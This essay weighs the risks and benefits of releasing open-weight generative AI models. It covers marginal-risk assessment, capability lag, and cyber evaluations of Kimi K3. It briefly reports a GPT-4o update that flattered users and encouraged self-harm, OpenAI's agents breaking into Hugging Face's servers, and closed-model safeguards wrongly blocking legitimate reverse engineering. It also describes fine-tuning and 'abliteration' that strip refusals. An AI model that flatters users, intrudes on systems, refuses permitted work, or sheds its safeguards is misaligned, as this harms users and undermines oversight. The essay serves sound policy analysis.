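# Do the benefits of open-source generative AI outweigh its risks? How to judge the claim in the near, mid and long term

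## The claim, the three stages and the terms of the dispute

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. The companies and research groups that build them must decide how much of each model to release. Some keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it for download, after which anyone can copy, alter and run it without asking permission. In 2024 Francisco Eiras of the University of Oxford and more than twenty co-authors argued that the benefits of publishing generative models outweigh the risks, for both the models of that time and the far more capable ones that might follow. The dispute has intensified since then because downloadable models have become closer in capability to the best commercial ones.

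### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

The weights of a model are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training. Developers first train a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, on trillions of fragments of text, mostly from the internet, which gives it grammar and general knowledge. They then train it on a much smaller set of carefully chosen examples and adjust it to human preferences, so that it follows instructions but declines some of them. A separate program, the inference code, uses the weights to answer a user's request. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

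Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. It takes far less data than the original training, so a law firm can fine-tune a model for legal drafting, or speakers of a minority language can improve its command of their language. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals or filters on the model's input and output.

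Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its training data and code. People often use the last two terms interchangeably, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, separates them by ranking models by how much access they give. Anthropic's Claude 4 accepts requests through the company's servers. OpenAI's GPT-5 also lets customers fine-tune it on OpenAI's servers. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 offer their weights for download. BLOOM, from the BigScience project, adds data and training code, with some limits on use. Many people call Llama open source, but Meta keeps the training code private and attaches a restrictive licence.

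In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) graded each component of 45 language models from 2019 to 2024 on a five-step scale from unpublished to unrestricted. Weights and inference code were roughly balanced between open and closed, but training data and the code and data for safety tests were mostly unpublished. The paper defines "open source" as releasing everything, including datasets, and some of the benefits it lists, such as tracing a model's biases to their source, require the data. The risks require only the weights, so the usual practice of releasing weights alone brings the full risk but only part of the benefit.

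### What changes once the weights are public

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say open-weight models are hard to manage because people can modify them at will, use them without oversight and share copies that can't be recalled.

Users who can modify a model can remove the safeguards that closed developers rely on. If they run the model themselves, they can switch off any filter outside it, and they can undo its trained refusals by fine-tuning it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. Many people have already removed these safeguards. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable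 to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An abliterated model has been stripped of its tendency to refuse.

The developer loses oversight when someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, because the requests don't pass through its servers and no other company sees them. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and shut accounts, as Anthropic did with users whose requests to Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons.

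Developers can withdraw a closed model but cannot fully recall an open one, as two OpenAI releases in 2025 show. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which by Casper and colleagues' count draws over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot withdraw that model in the same way. Hosting sites can take it down, which deters casual users, but copies remain in private hands. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that fixes, too, work only where downstream developers choose to adopt them.

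These properties also produce the benefits. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a 2024 list by Kapoor and colleagues that includes broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run a model locally, as well as the loss of recall and monitoring. In 2026, for example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified their reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

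Eiras and his co-authors reply that closed models share many of these weaknesses. Users "jailbreak" them by using specially worded requests to get past their refusals. Customers can fine-tune some of them into unsafe behaviour through the developer's own paid service, and an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of the company's models. The reply is strong on safeguards, which fail in both kinds of model, but weaker on recall. A developer that discovers a jailbreak in a closed model can normally change the model for every user at once. Developers of closed models lose that control only in exceptional cases such as a leak, whereas developers of open-weight models normally lose it permanently.

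### One claim in two papers

The claim exists in two versions, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. The narrower version appears in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, a position paper for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. In it, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argue for "responsible open sourcing" of near- and mid-term models. They call their position balanced: companies should be free to publish their models, and encouraged to do so where it makes economic sense, but not forced to. They reach no verdict on far more capable systems.

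The wording on regulation changed between versions. The preprint's abstract warns that tighter regulation is "likely to put at risk" the young field of open-source generative AI. *Position* (2024), the published version, concedes in its abstract that regulation is important but asks that it not endanger the field.

The longer paper, from May 2024 and with 25 authors, extends the claim to the long term and concludes that the benefits of open-source generative AI outweigh its risks overall. A disclaimer warns that not every author agrees with every view in the paper. The acknowledgements record travel grants and logistical help from Meta, which had organised the workshop where the work began and was then publishing the weights of its Llama models. The paper states that Meta had no editorial input.

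### Three stages without dates

Both papers divide the development of generative AI into three stages based on how widely people use the technology and what it can do, not on years.

The near-term stage is early use and exploration of existing technology. Existing technology here means deep learning, the training of large layered networks on large datasets, using the designs that dominated text and image generation in 2024. Investment and adoption are rising, and much of the activity is experimental.

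In the mid-term stage, adoption is widespread and developers scale up the same technology. Eiras and colleagues describe this as movement along a predictable "capability curve", where more resources and use bring greater benefits and risks, but capabilities have not radically improved. They expect systems that act on a user's behalf and models that handle several media to become common at this stage.

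The long-term stage begins when a technical advance makes AI dramatically more capable. The advance might be a new paradigm, a departure from deep learning or a much more efficient use of data. For their argument, Eiras and colleagues equate this stage with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They accept that this stage may never arrive, in which case the mid-term stage would be permanent.

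The long term is defined by a technical advance that causes a dramatic rise in capability. The paper does not specify which stage applies if steady scaling of the old technology produces that rise without the advance. This matters a great deal because the paper's argument changes where the long term begins.

### The argument, step by step

For the near and mid term, the reasoning of both papers comes down to four premises.

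1. The fair test of open release is its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what closed models and other existing tools already make possible.
2. Open release has large benefits. Researchers can inspect models and reproduce results, businesses can adapt models and keep their data to themselves, and communities that closed models serve badly can build what they need.
3. The marginal risk is small. Current models have limited capabilities, closed models also fail, and anyone who plans a grave attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill that a model cannot hand over.
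4. Good practice by developers, along with the existing work of online platforms, law enforcement and others, can contain most of the risk that remains.

The paper therefore concludes that the benefits outweigh the marginal risk and that governments should not restrict the open development of these models.

The long-term argument needs other premises, since AI capability is no longer limited at that stage. First, the paper argues that open development makes it more likely that people will learn to keep very capable systems in line with their makers' intentions, which it calls technical alignment. More scientists could work on the problem and notice failures earlier. Second, it argues that once makers can control such systems, a company or government that alone possessed one would have power that nobody could check, and that open release would spread that power. The paper concludes that openness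 lowers the risk of catastrophe.

The long-term conclusion therefore depends very little on the near-term evidence. Eiras and colleagues themselves call discussion of AGI "highly speculative". They also doubt that a developer could contain an uncontrollable system that appeared before technical alignment was achieved, whether or not its weights were public, so openness would hardly matter once such a system existed.

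Eiras and his co-authors want governments to regulate the misuse of models and to leave developers' practices voluntary. Someone might accept their claim on the condition that governance keeps pace, meaning that defences, rules and enforcement against a harmful capability are in place by the time open-weight models have it. That person must therefore decide whether the condition applies only to the people who use models or also to those who release them.

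### The objection from growing capability

The main objection is that much of the near-term case is right but will not stay right. Released weights are easy to modify, hard to monitor and impossible to recall, whether the model is weak or strong. A weak model gives an attacker little more than a web search would, so its marginal risk is small. A strong model may give real help, and if its developer fails to notice this before release, nobody can correct the error later. On this view, marginal risk grows as models improve, so past harmless releases are poor evidence about the next one.

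Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stated the objection briefly in July 2026. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worried about models that could assist cyber or biological attacks, where open weights may carry a higher risk than closed ones for the reasons just given. He opposed a ban and asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

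Amodei was writing during a political dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to talk of restrictions in Washington and the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. A group of companies that included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Amodei thinks that in some fields, access to such models is at least as likely to favour attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model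 might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence would take years.

Some parties to the dispute have a commercial stake in it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say this scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest firms.

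The objection does not by itself refute Eiras and his co-authors, because more capable models also bring greater benefits, and marginal risk could rise for a long time without overtaking those benefits. In the longer paper, they also argue that attackers will lose interest in old open models as better, well-guarded closed ones appear. This seems to me the weakest part of their case.

A closed model that refuses to help is no substitute for an open one that complies, and an older open model keeps its abilities when a better one comes out. Developers also keep releasing new open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of them on prominent benchmarks, and warns that small increases in marginal risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large increase in the total.

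## Deciding which stage a current model belongs to

Eiras and colleagues defend open release with one argument for the near and mid term and another for the long term, so anyone applying their claim to a model must first decide which stage it belongs to. The near term, a period of experimentation and early use, is over. Mozilla studied traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that eight of the ten busiest models there in August 2026 had open weights. It is harder to decide whether a model belongs to the mid term, when developers steadily scale up existing technology, or the long term, which begins with a technical advance.

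### Stage by technique or by capability

The longer paper's wording leaves it unclear which stage a model belongs to if scaling alone makes it dramatically more capable. The section on stages defines the long term by a technical advance, which would exclude such a model. The abstract doesn't mention technique. It describes near- and mid-term models as those "with similar capabilities to the ones currently available", meaning in spring 2024, and long-term models as more capable, so the same model would count as long-term.

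On the first reading, the stage depends on how developers built the model. The models of late 2026 come largely from scaling and from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for good results, such as code that passes a test. Neither was new in 2024, and Eiras and his co-authors describe a form of reinforcement learning as an ordinary step in training a chatbot. Architectures have changed gradually. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, replaces part of the usual mechanism for relating each fragment of text to all the earlier ones. Three of every four layers that do this work keep a fixed-size memory instead, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains. Moonshot says that this and other changes together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its previous model. Kimi K3 is still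 a deep-learning model trained on a large dataset, so the first reading places it in the mid term.

This test is imprecise. The paper sets no threshold for an advance, and its list of possible advances includes "more efficient data utilization" and ends with "among others". Moonshot's figure concerns computation, not data, but someone could still call a gain of that size a technical advance.

On the second reading, a model's stage depends only on what it can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats the related term "frontier AI" this way, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or training computation. It adds that the boundary shifts with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. The same weights could therefore change stage when someone connects them to better tools.

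The models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released half a year after the paper appeared, scores 129. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is 8 points. Eiras and his co-authors also argued that serious attackers need practical skill that a model cannot provide. Kimi K3 has since completed, without human help, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The paper equates the long-term stage with AGI, and it defines AGI so loosely that a supporter of the second reading could say the stage has already begun.

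The argument for release depends on the stage, and neither the mid-term nor the long-term argument fits these models well. If Kimi K3 is a mid-term model, the argument is that its marginal risk is small. But the evidence for that came from 2024 models, and classifying Kimi K3 as mid-term doesn't show that the finding still holds. If Kimi K3 is a long-term model, the argument is based on technical alignment and spreading power. That argument concerns systems that would give a sole owner unchecked power, and nobody has shown that a model able to break into a weakly defended network would do that.

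Developers can produce a jump in capability without a new paradigm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the results of two closed models in April 2026 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. This counts against one defence of the technique reading, which is that steady scaling follows a predictable curve, so governments can prepare.

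The capability reading is therefore more useful, provided it is applied to each dangerous ability separately. A model might still be mid-term in biology, where its help adds little, but past the mid term in cyber security. Staging each ability separately shows which harms need fresh evidence for the 2024 premise of limited capability.

### How far open-weight models trail

Closed models have usually reached new abilities before open-weight models. The time open-weight models take to catch up, called the capability lag, gives a rough forecast of when they will reach an ability that closed models already have. It is also the time defenders have to prepare.

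Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest index score and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index repeatedly from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an older leader as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

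That standard is lenient. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5. Their uncertainty ranges overlap widely. When the researchers required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. They say even six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. Their previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the general lag has grown slightly.

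In cyber security, the lag between open-weight models and the frontier seems to have shrunk. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months that the institute measured for models released between January and September 2025. The institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways.

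The first test was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the model had to plan and carry out by itself. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range.

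UK AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns against using the results to infer anything about other capabilities, so a four-month lag in cyber security is not evidence of the same lag in biology.

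Newer estimates fall on both sides of these figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one from October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. Another, from September, gives about 7 months on a visual and spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture. Also in September, Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. It calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The gap would close if this difference lasted, but Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

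The engineer Sebastian Raschka reports the shortest lags. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a second-hand account of his work, most open-weight models since May 2024 trailed closed models by two to six months on the day their weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, trailed by 64 days. These figures are lower than Epoch's average partly because Raschka measures the lag on release day, when it is shortest, while Epoch measures it every day, including the weeks when closed models move ahead and no new open-weight model appears.

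All of these methods measure how long ago a closed model had the same score, which is different from the current gap in score to the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index in June 2026. That matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 60. An open-weight model can be a few months behind and still be much weaker if closed models improved sharply in those months.

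### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (also called weights), but it uses only 104 billion of them for each fragment of text. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports the company's claim that it is the first to publish a model of this size.

On general tests, Kimi K3 comes close to the best closed models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the research firm RedMonk found it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a widely used general index, and below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka's tracker gives it a lag of 95 days, which is exactly the time between the release of GPT-5.5 and the release of Kimi K3's weights. However, its rank varied with the test. It came third on an older public test of fixing software bugs and tenth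 on an index of more practical work.

The gap is wider in cyber security. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of turning 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained the ability to run any code on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

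These scores compare what the models can do, which differs from what the public can get them to do. The testers switched off the outer safeguards of the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Irregular, a security company, ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and found a similar pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it is the first open-weight model to solve any of a set of long, multi-stage attack scenarios. No model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing on a harder set, which requires finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with knowledge of hacking than with keeping a long operation on course.

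The Decoder suggests another cause. An American official has accused Moonshot of distillation, that is, of training Kimi K3 on a Claude model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. The test results fit both this explanation and Irregular's. If The Decoder is right, models trained this way should have the longest lag in the fields that closed developers restrict most tightly.

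### Dating the arrival of a capability

The simulated network attack is a good worked example because both ends of the interval are on record. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, first finished all 32 steps in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

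Adding UK AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to April gives a date between August and November 2026 for the first open-weight model that could do the same. The older lag of 6 to 10 months gives October 2026 to February 2027. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, put the lag at 5 to 7 months and warned that open models might soon have cyber capabilities like those of Mythos. His estimate gives September 2026 at the earliest.

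UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3 had finished the attack in one of ten runs, and four days later anyone could download the weights. The interval was between three and four months, shorter than all of these forecasts.

How much this means depends on what counts as arrival. If arrival means that an open-weight model can finish the attack at all, it happened in July 2026. If it means finishing the attack as dependably as the best closed models, which succeed in six or seven runs out of ten, Kimi K3 had not arrived, and it was even further behind on the browser flaws. The first meaning is the right one for an attacker who can easily try again. The second matters more where a failed attempt alerts the defenders, although the simulation has no penalty for alerting them.

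One case can't show that the method works or fails. But the method erred in the dangerous direction here, and UK AISI says its lag figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. Someone who accepts open release only if governance keeps pace should plan for a lag at the short end of the range, or shorter.

### Errors in the start date, the score and the hardware

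A developer's own benchmarks can make an open-weight model seem to belong to a later stage than it does. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* suggests that open-weight models already match closed ones in some domains, but it relies on the developers' own reports. DeepSeek reported that its V3.2-Speciale beat GPT-5 and matched Gemini 3 Pro on many reasoning tests, and Moonshot reported record results in web search for Kimi K2.5. On Epoch's broader index, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and the standard version of DeepSeek V3.2 scores 146, against 150 for GPT-5 and 153 for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is imperfect because Speciale is a separate version, but it shows how open-weight models can match closed ones on selected tests and still trail them overall.

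Independent testers who use public benchmarks face a milder form of the same problem, because developers can train towards those benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public with private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight. Private tests may somewhat overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

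The start date is uncertain too. A closed developer may have had a capability for months before it releases a model or lets anyone test it, in which case the true lag is longer than the measured one. The end date can also be unclear, because a developer may announce a model well before it publishes the weights. RedMonk finds that these delays are growing, and that the reason has shifted from safety checks to commercial judgement. The delay was eleven days for Kimi K3 and 96 days for Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta never published the weights of its larger model, Behemoth.

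Hardware limits who can use a model once it is released. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running them requires 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have a copy lack the means to run it. In its comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

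A capability therefore reaches different users at different times. A government or a well-funded criminal group can run Kimi K3 as soon as the weights are released. Someone with a single graphics card must wait for a smaller model to match it, which Epoch estimated in August 2025 takes up to a year. That person could use the full model sooner through a hosting company, but the company could then monitor the requests.

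## Choosing what to compare an open release with

An assessor can use the capability lag to estimate when open-weight models will be able to do something dangerous, but not how much harm will follow, because people who want to do harm have other means. A fraudster who downloads a model to write fake invoices could perhaps have used a closed model, an older open-weight model or a hired writer. Marginal risk is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights, minus the expected harm if it doesn't. The second case is the baseline, and much of the dispute about marginal risk is about what the baseline should include.

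Eiras and his co-authors base their near- and mid-term case on marginal risk, and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report recorded wide agreement that it is the right measure for open release.

### Six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of the method. It began at a workshop that Princeton and Stanford held in September 2023, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024). The method draws on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. The assessor works through six steps for one kind of misuse at a time.

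1. Specify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given the answers to steps 2 and 3.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, allowing for new defences, some of which may use AI.
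6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty, for example about how fast models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Steps 2 and 3 keep an assessor from concluding that a model is dangerous just because it can produce something that looks harmful. A model that recites biological facts also found on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, and existing defences already deal with a scam email that every mail service blocks.

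Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only kinds of misuse that people have already thought of, and that it can't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release or against what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed. Marginal risk alone, whether low or high, therefore doesn't settle whether to release a model. The paper also leaves out scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control. That risk hardly exists without AI, so there is no ordinary baseline to compare it with, and the method can do little to test the long-term half of Eiras and colleagues' claim.

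### The steps applied to phishing and fraud

In phishing, a fraudster sends a message posing as a bank, a colleague or a supplier to obtain a password or a payment. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. This takes research and good writing, and a language model can do the writing cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues scored a 2023 study in which Hazell argued that language models could help criminals run spear phishing on a large scale.

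Hazell did the first step well by describing unskilled criminals who plan a campaign and leave the writing to a model. For an open release, the assessor should also state where the model runs, because a criminal who runs it on private hardware has no account for a company to close.

The second step requires a figure for the harm that phishing already does. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but no estimate of their overall effect on society. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a way to produce one. Its researchers break a scenario into parameters and estimate each for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and past cases. At least one expert in the field then reviews the whole scenario. For phishing, a simple chain would be:

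annual loss = messages sent × share that reach an inbox × share of readers who comply × average loss per victim

The assessor then estimates each factor again for criminals who have the model. If the model doubles the number of messages and nothing else changes, losses double. If mail services respond by halving the share of messages they let through, losses stay the same.

That makes the third step, on existing defences, decisive. Mail services and operating systems filter out many phishing messages, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that these filters work whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Hazell said little about how well the filters work. Email filters can't stop a caller who imitates a relative's voice, so voice-cloning fraud needs its own analysis. The 2019 voice-cloning study that Kapoor and colleagues scored described some precautions taken by companies that sold the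 technology, but hardly examined whether they worked.

On the fourth step, evidence of added risk, Hazell's study does not address whether open-weight models help criminals get past the filters. Later work suggests two possible sources of added risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sketches an attack on small and medium-sized businesses in which AI collects email addresses, writes malicious software and composes the phishing messages, so that each stage takes less skill and time. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the operator of a closed model can put hidden marks in its output to help others recognise machine-made text, but someone who runs an open-weight model can remove them. Both are plausible, but neither is a measurement of extra victims. A direct test would send comparable messages by human writers,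 closed models and open-weight models through working filters to consenting participants, and compare how many complied.

For the fifth step, defenders can improve their filters and use AI to detect fraud. Hazell discussed one such security model, made by Google, but did not establish whether existing defences were strong enough. On the sixth step, Kapoor and colleagues object that Hazell did not examine important assumptions, including whether existing defences would fail and how little it already cost to write such messages without AI. Making the messages cheaper to write would change little if writing them was never what held criminals back.

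For email, the case that one more open-weight release adds much risk is weak. Writing a plausible email takes little capability, many downloadable models can already do it, and the filters apply to emails from all of them. A model that could run a whole campaign, choosing targets and replying to victims for days, would affect more of the factors in the chain. The objection that marginal risk grows with capability is therefore weak for writing emails but much stronger for automating campaigns. Hazell's 2023 study predates the automated systems of 2026, so it can't show how much risk they add.

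### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues scored one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies of phishing, cyber attacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered no adequate evidence of marginal risk. The studies of voice cloning and nonconsensual sexual images offered some. Only the study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material completed all six steps of the analysis.

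This is a small sample, and Kapoor and colleagues did not require the studies to compare open models with closed ones. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. But the method doesn't always favour release. When the authors applied it, they found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and a considerable one for sexual images of real people.

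Their scores also help explain why the debate has been so bitter. Researchers who had completed different steps reached opposite conclusions and thought they disagreed about the facts. For example, one might show that a model can produce something harmful (part of step 4) and another might reply that the harm was already common (step 2), and both could be right.

### The same model against four baselines

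An assessor who completes every step can still get very different answers depending on the baseline. The table below uses invented numbers for one country's annual fraud losses, which would be 100 without any AI. In each case, losses are 124 after the new open-weight model is released.

| Baseline | Losses without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 24 |
| Closed models with safeguards that work | 104 | 20 |
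| Closed models as criminals actually misuse them | 115 | 9 |
| The same, plus open-weight models already released | 122 | 2 |

The no-AI baseline measures what AI as a whole has added. It suits experiments that compare people who use a model with people who have only a search engine. But it overstates the harm a new model adds, because it includes harm that other models already cause.

The second baseline makes closed models look safer than they are. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because its safeguards fail too.

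The third baseline accounts for those failures, but outsiders can seldom measure them because the developers hold the records of misuse. This baseline also changes after release day. Companies can block newly discovered misuse of their closed models, which lowers losses in the baseline world, while copies of the open-weight model stay as they are. A comparison made only on release day will therefore understate the losses the open-weight model adds over its lifetime.

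With the last baseline, almost any release looks harmless once a similar model is available for download. Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On the browser-flaw test, it did better than the open-weight GLM-5.2 but far worse than the American closed models, so it adds nothing compared with their full abilities. But the test ran the closed models without their outer safeguards, so it didn't measure what they give ordinary customers, which is all an attacker without special access can get.

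The right baseline depends on the decision. For a developer deciding whether to publish one model, the last baseline is correct, because the other open-weight models will exist whatever the developer decides. A government setting policy for all open-weight models can't use that baseline, because the policy affects the models in it. Eiras and his co-authors make a claim about open release in general, so the fair test is the third baseline, which consists of closed models as people really misuse them and older tools such as web search. Anyone who defends the general claim by showing that each new open model resembles the previous one is assuming part of what they set out to prove.

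Once the baseline is settled, the comparison should give the amount of harm as well as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### When the baseline moves

The last baseline can hide a large total rise in risk when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each open-weight release raises the risk of some harm by 5% over its level after the previous release. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the risk has risen by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). An assessor would probably have opposed a single release that caused the whole rise.

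*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this objection about open weights in particular. It accepts that comparing a new model with others on the market can be useful, but says developers must not justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one. It calls that practice "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can also exploit the rule. If its next model would add too much risk, it can reach the same level in smaller steps, each of which passes. Having many developers makes this worse. In the post's example, ten companies that each add 1% to the risk every month raise the total by about 10% a month. If that continued, the total would more than triple in a year.

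Closed developers have written such comparisons into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for allowing such comparisons to justify deployment.

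The reasoning behind such rules is that a strict safeguard achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues reply that total risk would stay level only under certain conditions. One is that harm doesn't grow with the number of users, yet bad health advice does more damage when more people receive it. Another is that models don't become more dangerous in combination, but someone might use two models with different strengths for a task neither could do alone. They also fear that one careless developer could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at the same time.

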